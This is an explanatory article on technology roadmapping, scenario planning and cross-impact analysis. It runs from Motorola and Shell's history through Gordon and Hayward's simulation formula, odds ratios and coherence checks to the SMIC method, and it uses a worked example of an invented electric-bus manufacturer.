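# Cross-impact analysis and scenario planning for technology roadmaps

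## What roadmaps, scenarios and cross-impacts are

A technology roadmap is a dated chart that links the markets an organisation expects to serve, the products it plans to sell there, the technologies those products need and the research expected to produce those technologies. Companies, industry associations and governments use roadmaps to plan and coordinate work, often ten or more years ahead. Scenario planning is the practice of preparing for several possible futures instead of only the one that seems most likely. Cross-impact analysis is a family of techniques for working out which developments are likely to occur together, based on judgements about how much each one raises or lowers the likelihood of the others. Planners can use both methods to examine what happens to a roadmap if its assumptions about the future are wrong.

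### A roadmap and the future behind it

Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, credits roadmapping to the electronics company Motorola in the 1970s. Motorola's first published roadmap dealt with car radios and looked ten years ahead. Motorola was probably not the only origin, since NASA and aerospace firms such as Lockheed Martin and Rockwell also used roadmaps in the 1960s and 70s. In 1992 the semiconductor industry published the first roadmap for a whole sector. Companies usually keep their own roadmaps confidential, so this public one did much to make the method known.

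Suppose a manufacturer of city buses draws a roadmap for its electric models. A much reduced version might look like this.

| Layer | 2027–28 | 2029–30 | 2031–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Cities open low-emission zones | Cities order electric buses for short routes | Cities stop buying diesel buses |
| Product | Bus with 200 km range | Same bus, faster charging | Bus with 400 km range |
| Technology | Present battery pack | Fast depot charger | Denser battery pack |
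| Research | Trials of new battery cells | Safety tests of a new pack | Trials of the next cells |

On a real chart, arrows join the boxes. One chain runs from the cell trials to the safety tests, the denser pack, the 400 km bus and finally the cities that have given up diesel. By following the arrows back from the market, the manufacturer can see that the cell trials have to start in 2027 if the long-range bus is to be ready by 2032. The manufacturer can also follow them forwards to see what a new cell would be good for. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023) calls the market layer the "know-why", the product layer the "know-what" and the layers beneath it the "know-how".

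The chart has one box for the market in 2031–32, and that box describes only one future. If battery prices stay high, or if the cities postpone their diesel ban, the manufacturer will have spent five years on a bus that few customers want, without any warning on the chart. Roadmaps in general have this limitation. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues quote a bill put before the US Congress in 2009 that describes a roadmap as the "best current estimate" of what research and development a technology needs, and such an estimate allows only one value per box. They recommend updating the chart regularly because its assumptions go out of date. That is sensible, but an update in 2031 cannot recover the money spent on cell trials in 2027. Motorola recognized part of the problem early on. According to Phaal, it required a "minority report" alongside each roadmap so that the consensus did not hide dissenting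 views.

### Factors, states and probabilities

To describe other futures precisely, the bus maker has to name what it is unsure of, such as the price of battery packs in 2032 and whether the diesel ban will be in force by then. Each of these is a *factor* (some writers say "descriptor"), an uncertain feature of the future that can take one of several *states*. The states of a factor must exclude one another and cover every case, so "cheap" and "expensive" batteries need an agreed price that divides them. In cross-impact work, a *scenario* is a choice of one state for each factor, such as cheap batteries and a ban in force.

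Outside cross-impact analysis, the word "scenario" is used more loosely. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) found more than two dozen definitions, and settled on defining a scenario as a product that describes a possible future state, tells the story of how that state might come about, or does both. A cross-impact scenario is only an outline of such a story, and someone still has to write the rest.

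Now let the manufacturer's planners attach probabilities. These numbers are invented, like the buses.

| | Ban in force | Ban postponed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap batteries | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Dear batteries | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The four numbers in the middle are *joint probabilities*, one for each scenario. Together they form the *joint distribution*, and they have to add up to one. The totals at the edges are *marginal probabilities*: the planners think cheap batteries 60 per cent likely, whatever the cities do. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one state on the supposition that another holds. If batteries are cheap, the probability of a ban is 0.42 divided by 0.60, which is 0.70. If batteries are dear, it is 0.08 divided by 0.40, or 0.20. The same rule run the other way gives the joint probability from the other two:

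P(cheap and ban) = P(cheap) × P(ban, given cheap) = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

So supposing that batteries are cheap raises the probability of a ban from 0.50 to 0.70. A *cross-impact* is an effect like this, of one state or event on the likelihood of another (or, in versions without probabilities, on the support for it). The *cross-impact matrix* lists these effects for every pair. The conditional probability alone does not show which way the influence runs. Cheap batteries may make it easier for cities to ban diesel, or a ban may bring in the orders that make batteries cheap.

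Planners need to estimate the joint probabilities in the middle of the table because the marginals at the edges, which experts find much easier to supply, do not determine them. With marginals of 0.60 and 0.50, the probability of cheap batteries together with a ban could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. It would be 0.30 if the two factors were independent. The planners put it at 0.42 because they judged the factors to be linked, and the long-range bus justifies its cost only in that scenario.

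Even at 0.42, this future is less likely than not, although the roadmap shows it as though it were the only one. The probability falls further with every factor the planners add. Suppose the bus also needs a timely grid connection at the depots, and the planners put the chance of that at 0.75 if batteries are cheap and the ban holds. The probability of the future on the roadmap is then 0.42 × 0.75, or just under 0.32.

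The number of scenarios is the product of the number of states of each factor. Two factors with two states each give four scenarios, and five factors with three states each give 243, which a committee could read through. Eleven factors with three states each give 177,147. At one minute per scenario, one person working forty hours a week would need about 74 weeks to read them all, and the scenarios' average probability would be less than one in 177,000. Real projects go beyond eleven factors. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, describes software from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, that handled up to 24 factors with two to four states each. Even with two states each, 24 factors give almost 16.8 million scenarios.

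There are far fewer pairs. Eleven factors form 55, which a group of experts can discuss. This makes cross-impact methods practical, because people judge the pairs and a procedure uses those judgements to assess combinations of all the factors. Much of the technical literature examines whether judgements about pairs hold enough information for this.

### Forecast, scenario, plan, roadmap

People use *forecast*, *scenario* and *plan* interchangeably, and the confusion does some harm. A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen, such as "battery packs will fall below the agreed price by 2032", and it may carry a probability. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) depicts a forecast as one path from the present to one future, and *scenarios* as several paths to several futures. It treats a scenario as neither a prediction nor a wish, and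 does not count a high and a low value for the same oil price as two scenarios. A *plan* is a set of decisions about one's own actions, such as starting the cell trials in 2027. It can be good or bad but, unlike a forecast, it cannot be true or false.

A roadmap mixes forecasts and plans. In the bus example, the market row is almost all forecast, since the manufacturer does not decide when cities ban diesel, while the research row is almost all plan. The rows between depend on both. Because all the rows share a time axis and use the same kind of box, it is easy to forget which boxes the manufacturer controls. Scenario work mainly concerns the boxes it does not control.

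Even specialists do not agree on the terminology. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in sorting scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target. By that usage a forecast is one kind of scenario, and so, roughly, is a roadmap with a fixed goal. Here "scenario" always means an answer to the question of what can happen. Millett argues that scenarios can count as forecasts if "forecast" covers any considered expectation, and once a scenario carries a probability it is hard to distinguish from a forecast.

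### From Kahn to three schools

Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote hypothetical sequences of events that led to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. They wanted to convince the US Air Force that different sequences could end very differently. Millett compares these scenarios to the synopsis of a play or film. Kahn presented them as possibilities and saw no need for probabilities. He later founded the Hudson Institute and turned to the future of whole societies. He and Anthony Wiener contributed an article on the next thirty-three years to Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967).

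Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, then went to Kahn to find out whether his method would work for business. Kahn had used "scenario" to mean a path, and according to Millett they changed it to mean an end state, whatever the route. Wilson's team produced four futures for the American consumer market and gave them rough probabilities. Wack refused to use probabilities, and others followed his example.

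Methods multiplied afterwards, so much that one reviewer spoke of "methodological chaos". *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts them into three schools, which Bishop and colleagues describe in turn.

*Intuitive logics* is the Shell approach, which the consultancy Global Business Network later spread. The method needs no arithmetic. A team ranks the forces at work by importance and uncertainty, picks two, crosses them to get four combinations and writes a story for each.

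*Probabilistic modified trends* originated with Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon, whom Millett describes as colleagues of Kahn at RAND. It includes trend impact analysis, which adjusts an extrapolated trend for events that might disturb it, and cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Helmer first tried out as a game. Bishop and colleagues think the label covers two quite different techniques that share the same inventors and a quantitative approach.

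*La Prospective* is the French school of Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. Michel Godet continued it and built software for it, including SMIC PROB-EXPERT, which performs a form of cross-impact analysis. Two of the schools therefore use cross-impact analysis, but most practitioners know only intuitive logics. Bishop and colleagues regret this, though they call intuitive logics an excellent technique.

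### What happened at Shell

Intuitive logics owes much of its standing to Shell's experience, which Wack (1985) describes from the inside in *Scenarios*. From 1965 Shell used a worldwide planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed more of the same. In 1970 its French subsidiary, where Wack then worked, tried scenarios based on whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil regime. This gave four scenarios, in a table like the one for the buses. Wack found them nearly useless for decisions because they restated uncertainties that everybody knew about and pointed to simplistic strategies that contradicted one another.

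Wack concluded that planners should first find out what was already settled. For oil, this meant studying each producing country. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend if it pumped as much as the companies hoped. No country had both ample reserves and a great need for the money. In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975, when the companies were due to renegotiate their agreement with the exporting countries. In the B family, there was enough oil, in one version only because three very unlikely things happened at once. The B scenarios were meant to show managers how weakly supported their usual assumptions were. The meetings went well, but no more than a third of Shell's critical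 decision centres then acted on what they had heard. The oil embargo began in the autumn of 1973.

Shell anticipated the oil shock only in part, contrary to the popular account. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviews the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The January 1973 book expected a break in oil prices and supply before 1980 in three of its scenarios, but its highest price, in a scenario named "Energy Crisis", was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson had privately told Shell's chairman $10 to $12, and reports that the actual rise was in line with this. The planners therefore had the direction right, the date somewhat late and the size much too small. Jenny Andersson goes further in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history written from the scenario archive, and writes of "mythologization". She argues that the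 scenarios also served to persuade governments and the public that the oil companies had a future.

The scenarios did not always lead to good investments either. Jefferson links the early ones, which gave nuclear energy a large share, to Shell's purchase of half of the reactor business Gulf General Atomics in 1973. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built at a profit, and Gulf bought back Shell's half.

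It is hard to tell whether scenario planning helped Shell on balance. Shell may have come through the 1970s in much better shape than its competitors, a common judgement that Ringland, Ilevbare and colleagues repeat in *Scenarios and roadmapping*. But Shell phased out its old planning system as it brought in the new one, so we can't compare its results with how it would have done under the old system during the same embargo.

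The bus maker would first need to know how to turn judgements about pairs of factors into scenarios, with or without probabilities. It would then need to know how the scenarios change a dated chart, for instance by adding flex points, places where the plan may have to change if a named development occurs. The planners behind a 2009 roadmap for mobile television had to work through both steps. Some years later, the bus maker would face the same doubt about whether the effort had been worth it. Shell's own people disagree even about when their best-known scenarios appeared. Wack puts "the Rapids", the name for the turbulent years ahead, in 1973, while Jefferson puts it in October 1974, a year after the embargo.

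## Cross-impact as a change in probability

The bus maker's planners put the probability of a diesel ban at 0.50, or 0.70 if batteries turn out cheap. Cross-impact analysis began as a way to make such adjustments for dozens of events at once, first with cards and a die and then with a computer.

### The game

In 1966 Gordon and Helmer asked whether a forecast could be based on people's judgements of how future events affect one another. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that they built the idea into a game called *Future*, and that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company produced many thousands of copies and gave them away as a promotion. The Computer History Museum's record *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance* lists Hans Goldschmidt as a third designer. The box held sixty event cards, a twenty-sided die and play money in notes of one and five billion "future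 dollars".

Each card described one event and gave its probability, which was largely Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. A player rolled the die to decide whether the event happened. (In Gordon's account, an event happens when the number rolled is at least as high as its probability. That would make likely events rare, so the rule was presumably the reverse.) If the event happened, the player turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events. Event 12 might become 10 per cent more likely and event 53 might become 15 per cent less likely, with a brief reason for each. The game ended with one stack of events that had happened and one of events that had not, which together made up a scenario.

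Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, as a company invests in research. Gordon points out that the best investment might be in a different event whose cross-impact raised the probability of the one the player wanted.

A single game produces one scenario, which depends heavily on luck. Estimating probabilities requires playing many times and counting the outcomes.

### The 1968 program

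Gordon and Hayward wrote a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play the game. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation with new random numbers each time and counting the results.

1. The analysts list the events and give each an initial probability of occurring by a set year.
2. For every ordered pair of events, they estimate whether the first would raise or lower the probability of the second, and how strongly. Ten events need 90 of these estimates and forty need 1,560.
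3. The program picks an event at random.
4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below the event's current probability.
5. If the event occurs, the program updates the probabilities of the events it has not yet decided.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has decided every event. This is one run, and it produces one scenario.
7. It restores the initial probabilities and starts again. Gordon and Hayward used a thousand runs. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its final probability.

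They made one exception to the random order. If one event had to come before another, the program tested it first.

For step 5 they needed a formula. Let P be the current probability of the affected event and S the strength of the impact, between 0 and 1. Let k be +1 if the impact raises the probability and −1 if it lowers it. The horizon lies t years ahead, and the event that has just occurred does so in year m. The new probability P′ is then

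P′ = P + k × S × (t − m)/t × P × (1 − P)

Suppose the planners look ten years ahead, expect cheap batteries in year five, and judge the strength of their effect on the ban to be 0.8. The ban's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60. With this formula, an impossible event stays impossible, a certain event stays certain, and an event at the end of the period has no effect on the others.

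The formula is a quadratic in P, which Gordon and Hayward chose largely for convenience. The factor P × (1 − P) is never more than 0.25 and is small when P is near 0 or 1, so even the strongest impact cannot raise a probability of 0.20 above 0.36. Selwyn Enzer, who later worked on the method with Gordon at the Institute for the Future, objected that a breakthrough can make a remote possibility likely. Another drawback is that the result depends on the order of the impacts. If an impact of full strength raises a probability of 0.50 and an equally strong one then lowers it, the result is 0.56, but in the opposite order it is 0.44.

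Gordon and Hayward tried the program on two problems: the past decision to deploy the American Minuteman missile, and the future of transport. In the transport study, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other future mode of travel, and they suggested that changing customer preferences, social customs and technical innovations might favour these trains. They also raised the initial probabilities of chosen events to see how a policy of supporting those events would affect the others.

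Neither study tests whether the method forecasts well. Gordon and Hayward supplied all the estimates themselves, and in the missile case they knew the outcome when they did so. The gain for underground trains follows from the impacts they entered. The program calculated the combined effect of those impacts so that they didn't have to work it out in their heads.

### Multipliers and odds ratios

Suppose an expert says that cheap batteries have an impact of 2 on some other event. The simplest reading is that they make it twice as likely. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, use a *multiplier* of this kind. With C as the multiplier,

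P(a, given b) = C × P(a)

The other reading is that cheap batteries double the *odds*, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. An *odds ratio* R multiplies the odds, which gives

P′ = R × P / (1 − P + R × P)

| Initial probability | With a multiplier of 2 | With an odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 (impossible) | 0.75 |
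| 0.90 | 1.80 (impossible) | 0.95 |

For unlikely events, multiplying the probability gives nearly the same result as multiplying the odds. For likely events, multiplying the probability can give a result above 1, since an event with a probability of 0.60 can't become more than 1.67 times as likely. Even modest multipliers can do this when a program applies them in succession. For example, two multipliers of 1.5 raise a probability of 0.50 to 1.125.

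The multiplier is still the easier of the two to explain, and Roponen and Salo cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at supplying numbers. Their method avoids impossible results by treating the multipliers as statements about the joint distribution and using optimisation to find probabilities that fit them, instead of updating step by step.

Step-by-step methods moved to odds ratios, which Enzer introduced to replace the quadratic. An odds ratio of 20, for example, raises an event's probability from 0.20 to 0.83. In Gordon's later version of the method, experts don't have to think in odds, because they state the new probability and the program calculates the ratio. In one of Gordon's illustrations, event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.50, so the ratio is 4.5.

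This version also lets an event affect the others by failing to occur. The program does not ask the experts for that effect but derives it from the rule that

P(a) = P(b) × P(a, given b) + P(not b) × P(a, given not b)

The last probability is the only unknown in the rule. An example run uses the four events from Gordon's illustration, with initial probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.50, and invented random numbers.

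| Event tested | Its probability | Number drawn | Result | Event 1 now at | Event 3 now at | Event 4 now at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Occurs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Fails | 0.85 | – | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.61 | Fails | 0.85 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | Occurs | – | – | – |

The run ends in a scenario where events 1 and 2 occur and events 3 and 4 do not. Event 1 had an initial probability of 0.25, but two updates made it very likely before the run reached it.

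Panula-Ontto, in *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, notes that the order of the updates doesn't matter with odds ratios, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The first update also always gives exactly the probability the expert estimated. Every later update relies on what Enzer called "constant change of odds", the assumption that an event multiplies the odds of another by the same ratio whatever else has happened.

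The assumption fails when either of two events would be enough to bring about a third. Suppose a subsidy and cheap batteries would each, alone, raise the probability that a city orders electric buses from 0.50 to 0.90. Each has an odds ratio of 9, so under this assumption the two together multiply the odds by 81 and raise the probability to 0.99. But the subsidy might add almost nothing once batteries are cheap. Gordon accepts that real interactions may involve three or more events, but points out that asking about them would make collecting judgements vastly more complicated.

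### Causes and clues

In Gordon's method, experts answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" They can interpret it in two ways. On the *causal* reading, m happens and then changes the probability of n. On the *informational* reading, someone learns that m happens at some point and revises the probability of n, regardless of which event comes first or whether either causes the other.

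The conditional and causal readings often give similar numbers, but not always. Suppose a rival of the bus maker will launch a long-range bus with probability 0.80 if batteries are going to be cheap and 0.20 if they are not, because the rival has seen the suppliers' price lists. The planners put the probability of cheap batteries at 0.60. The probability of a launch is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, and the probability of cheap batteries given a launch is 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.86. News of a launch should therefore raise the planners' estimate from 0.60 to 0.86. But the launch does not make batteries cheaper, so the causal impact is zero. A manufacturer that enters 0.86 in the matrix and then uses the matrix to test a policy of licensing its design to the rival would wrongly conclude that the policy lowers battery prices.

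Specialists have not settled on one reading. Roponen and Salo choose the informational one and state that their formula implies no order in time. Turoff and Banuls (2011) treat the task as inferring causal relations, since many of the events can happen only once and have no record from which to calculate a probability. Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972) had already proposed a calculus for events whose sequence matters. Mitchell and Tydeman reported that the question frequently confused participants, and that many took it to mean that the first event had already happened.

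The informational and causal readings allow different sets of numbers. On the informational reading, the probability that two events both happen must be the same whichever event the calculation starts from. In Gordon's illustration, event 2 has a probability of 0.40 and raises the probability of event 1 to 0.60, so both happen with probability 0.24. But event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and raises the probability of event 2 to 0.50, which gives 0.125. These results contradict each other on the informational reading but need not on the causal one, because the first describes a world where event 2 comes first and the second a world where event 1 does. A simulation of those two events alone would start with each half the time, so it would give a probability of about 0.18, the average of the two results.

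Random order also somewhat weakens the causal reading. In another of Gordon's examples, on the chemical industry, the experts give declining returns on conventional research a probability of 0.20, which they would lower to 0.05 if computers took over much of chemical research. When Gordon makes the computer takeover certain, the simulation gives 0.13. In a second test, the experts estimate that government intervention would raise the probability of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.40, but the simulation gives 0.29. Both results are about halfway between the initial probability and the experts' figure.

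The likely reason is that a program that picks events at random decides the supposed cause before its effect in only half of the runs. In the other half, it has already decided the effect at the old probability. Panula-Ontto notes more generally that the method does not guarantee that a policy comes before the outcomes it is meant to influence. Planners who want to test a policy should therefore have the program decide it first, as Gordon and Hayward did for events that had to precede others. Otherwise the test will understate the policy's effect by roughly half.

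### Counting an influence twice

If the bus maker asks an expert how likely a diesel ban is by 2032, the answer probably already reflects the battery prices the expert expects. A program that then raises the ban's probability whenever batteries turn out cheap counts the same influence twice. Enzer criticised the 1968 program for this, because only events that occurred affected the probabilities of others.

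In the bus example, the planners' 0.50 for the ban is a weighted average of 0.70 with cheap batteries and 0.20 with expensive ones. Suppose the program decides the battery outcome first, raises the ban's probability to 0.70 if batteries are cheap, and leaves it at 0.50 if they are expensive. The ban then occurs in 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62 of the runs. The increase comes from leaving out the fall to 0.20 when batteries stay expensive, not from any new information.

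Gordon describes two ways to avoid this. Experts can estimate each event's probability on the assumption that the others have not occurred. The ban then starts at a probability of 0.20, cheap batteries raise it to 0.70, and the final probability of 0.50 is new information. Or they can estimate each probability with all the other events in mind, which Gordon considers more elegant and more common. The ban then starts at 0.50, and the simulation should return about the same probability.

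The second approach allows a check that Gordon calls a *calibration run*, in which the analysts run the matrix before changing anything and compare the final probabilities with the initial ones. Gordon attributes any differences to inconsistent judgements, or to combinations of three or more events that pairwise estimates leave out. Panula-Ontto (2016) draws the same distinction in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*. The final probabilities express the indirect impacts if the experts judged each event in isolation, but otherwise a large difference from the initial probabilities may be a sign of faulty estimates.

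The calibration run is a weaker check than it seems, because the program sets the effect of non-occurrence so that the average equals the initial probability. With only two events, the run will always return the initial probabilities, apart from sampling error, whatever the expert meant by them.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a timely grid connection at 0.45 if batteries are expensive and 0.60 if they are cheap. If the chance of cheap batteries is 0.60, the expert's overall estimate is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.54. The program treats 0.45 as the overall estimate, calculates a probability of 0.225 with expensive batteries, and returns 0.45. The run looks perfectly calibrated even though the program has used the expert's figure incorrectly. Only gross errors of this kind would show up, such as treating the ban's 0.20 as an overall estimate, which would produce a negative probability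 with expensive batteries.

Asking the expert about expensive batteries as well is safer. Godet's SMIC method collects two probabilities for each event, one if another event occurs and one if it does not, so that the analysts can compare the average with the initial estimate. This requires more questions, and the answers are often inconsistent, so the analysts then need a method for making them coherent.

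### Rare scenarios

Gordon and Hayward counted how often each event occurred across the runs. A thousand runs are enough to estimate an event probability of 0.50 to within about 0.03. Johnson, who studied how many runs the method needs, thought that event probabilities settled after about fifty. That is optimistic, because chance would still typically shift an estimate of 0.50 by 0.07. Each run also produces a complete scenario, so an analyst can count scenarios in the same way, but the results are much less reliable.

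In a thousand simulation runs, a scenario with a true probability of 0.001 appears once on average and has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all. Estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100,000 runs. Eleven factors with three states each give 177,147 scenarios. The average scenario would need almost 18 million runs for the same precision, and a thousand runs could reach less than 0.6 per cent of the scenarios. Roponen and Salo give this as a reason to avoid simulation, because a rare scenario may still have severe consequences. For the bus maker, the new battery pack might fail its safety tests in the same year that the diesel ban takes effect and the main supplier goes bankrupt.

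A modern computer can easily run so small a model eighteen million times, so sampling error is now a smaller problem than errors in the model. More runs do not reduce model errors, which build up in rare scenarios because these often depend on a long chain of updates. If five odds ratios in a row are each a fifth too low, the final odds are too low by a factor of about three.

Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, gave bounds on the probability that several events all occur or all fail to occur, and suggested using these bounds instead of Monte Carlo runs. The range of 0.10 to 0.50 for the probability of cheap batteries together with a ban is a simple example.

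## From pairwise judgements to scenario probabilities

A simulation estimates each scenario's probability by counting how often it occurs. The alternative is to treat the scenario probabilities as unknowns, turn each judgement into an equation about them, and solve. This works only if the judgements are consistent with one another, and even then there are usually many solutions.

### Coherence limits

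A set of probability judgements is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose an expert gives event A a probability of 0.8 and event B a probability of 0.5. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 80 and B in 50. Even if all 20 futures without A are among those 50, A still happens in the other 30. The probability of A given B therefore cannot be below 30/50, or 0.6. If the expert puts it at 0.5, the three judgements are incoherent.

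The same reasoning gives a range for any two events:

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(B) ≤ P(A, given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If the left side falls below 0 or the right side rises above 1, the usual limits of 0 and 1 apply. Gordon derives this range and gives an example in which two events have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, so the probability of the first given the second must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. When an answer falls outside the range, only the experts can decide which figure to change. Gordon sees what they learn from this as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

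When experts judge a pair of events in both directions, the two conditional probabilities must also imply the same joint probability. If P(A) is 0.6, P(B) is 0.3 and P(A given B) is 0.9, then both events happen with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so P(B given A) must be 0.27/0.6 = 0.45. An estimate of 0.30 would be incoherent, even though the range allows anything up to 0.5.

In Gordon's four-event example, all twelve conditional probabilities lie within their limits, yet each of the six pairs of events gives two different joint probabilities. The probability that events 3 and 4 both happen is 0.45 if the calculation starts from event 3 and 0.275 if it starts from event 4. The figures may still describe causal effects, but no joint distribution has them as its conditional probabilities.

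Multipliers can also be checked. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) points out that the multipliers for one outcome, weighted by the probabilities of the states they apply to, must average exactly 1. Suppose the bus maker's planners say that cheap batteries make a diesel ban 1.5 times as likely and expensive batteries make it half as likely. If cheap batteries have a probability of 0.60, the average is 0.60 × 1.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 1.10. The planners would then expect news about battery prices to raise their estimate of the ban on average, so they should have raised it already.

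Judgements that are consistent for every pair of events can still be inconsistent for three events together. For example, experts might judge that three rival battery chemistries each have a probability of 0.5 of reaching the market, and that the success of one cuts the chance of each of the others to 0.2. Every pair then succeeds together with probability 0.10, which is within the limits. In any one future, the number of successes minus the number of pairs of successes is 0 if no chemistry succeeds, 1 if one does, 2 − 1 = 1 if two do, and 3 − 3 = 0 if all three do. Its average therefore cannot exceed 1, but the judgements imply an average of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so they contradict each other.

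### Do experts keep to the rules?

People's probability judgements are often inconsistent with each other. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, although two events together can't be likelier than one of them. No individual contradicted themselves, because each group answered only one of the questions. But the result suggests that people who judge scenarios by how convincing they sound may overestimate the probability of detailed ones.

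Salo and colleagues warn, citing Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), that cross-impact statements gathered without guidance may fit no probability distribution. Roponen and Salo describe a case from a workshop on 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces. The experts judged that stable growth of the industry would raise or leave unchanged the probability of every possible level of printing costs. One of those levels has to occur, so raising the probability of one must lower the probability of another. Roponen and Salo found less obvious contradictions throughout the matrix. Their own teaching example, the electricity supply of an invented island, also has plausible multipliers, but its joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewables add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

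Some of this incoherence comes from the questionnaire, which can make a matrix incoherent even when the beliefs behind it are sound. The Finnish experts answered on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, which stood for multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. On that scale the bus maker's planners could not coherently say that cheap batteries favour a ban. If they choose 1.5 for cheap batteries, the rule about averages requires 0.25 for expensive ones, which is not on the scale. If they choose 2 or 3, it requires a negative multiplier for expensive ones.

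### Why coherent pairs are not enough

Pairwise judgements can be coherent and still not determine the probability of a scenario. Suppose that events A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5, and that each pair happens together with probability 0.25. Every pairwise conditional probability is then 0.5 and every multiplier is 1, so learning that one event has happened does not change the probability of either of the others. The probability that all three happen could still be anything from 0 to 0.25.

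Call it x. A and B happen together with probability 0.25, and x of that belongs to futures where C happens too, so A and B happen without C with probability 0.25 − x. The same goes for the other two pairs. A happens alone with the probability that remains for it:

0.5 − x − 2 × (0.25 − x) = x

B alone and C alone also have probability x. Subtracting all of these from 1 leaves 0.25 − x for the future in which none of the events happens.

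| Scenario | Probability | If x = 0 | If x = 0.125 | If x = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three happen | x | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two happen (each of 3 scenarios) | 0.25 − x | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One happens (each of 3 scenarios) | x | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| None happens | 0.25 − x | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

No probability can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 0.25, and every value in that range agrees with all the judgements. If the long-range bus needs all three events, its chance could be anywhere from zero to one in four, even though the experts have already answered every question about single events and pairs.

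The gap widens quickly as events are added. Three events have eight scenarios, whose probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves seven numbers to find, and judgements about single events and pairs fix six of them. With ten events, they fix at most 55 of 1,023 numbers, and with eleven factors of three states each, at most 242 of 177,146. Eleven factors also form 165 triples, which is usually too many to ask about, though Roponen and Salo note that analysts could easily add judgements about individual triples.

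### Three ways to choose

Any method that produces one probability per scenario has to fill this gap. All such methods require the probabilities to be non-negative and sum to 1. They differ in how strictly they treat the judgements and in what they do when several distributions fit.

*An Elementary Cross-Impact Model* by Norman Dalkey (1971), reprinted in Linstone and Turoff's handbook *The Delphi Method* (1975), resolves contradictions in the matrix before turning to scenarios. Once the matrix is coherent, the judgements become exact constraints, with no objective to minimise. The probabilities of the scenarios in which an event happens must add up to its stated probability, and those of the scenarios in which events A and B both happen must add up to P(A, given B) × P(B). According to Roponen and Salo, the result is a feasible set of scenario probabilities. In the three-event example, that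 set is the whole range of x.

Duperrin and Godet's SMIC 74, published in 1975, accepts incoherent answers and corrects them. An expert gives a probability for each event and, for each ordered pair, the probability of one event if the other happens and if it does not. Let π stand for the probabilities that the method is to find, so that π(i and j) is the sum over all scenarios in which events i and j both happen. SMIC then minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

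[P(i, given j) × P(j) − π(i and j)]² + [P(i, given not j) × P(not j) − π(i and not j)]²

subject only to the two constraints that all the methods share. The expert's probabilities for single events are not binding, and the solution returns corrected values for them. With six events, the usual size for SMIC, the expert supplies 66 numbers to find 64 scenario probabilities, which sounds like plenty. But coherent answers to those 66 questions contain only 21 independent facts, 6 about single events and 15 about pairs. Many distributions therefore fit equally well, and Godet's rule is to take the one that gives the likeliest scenario the highest probability.

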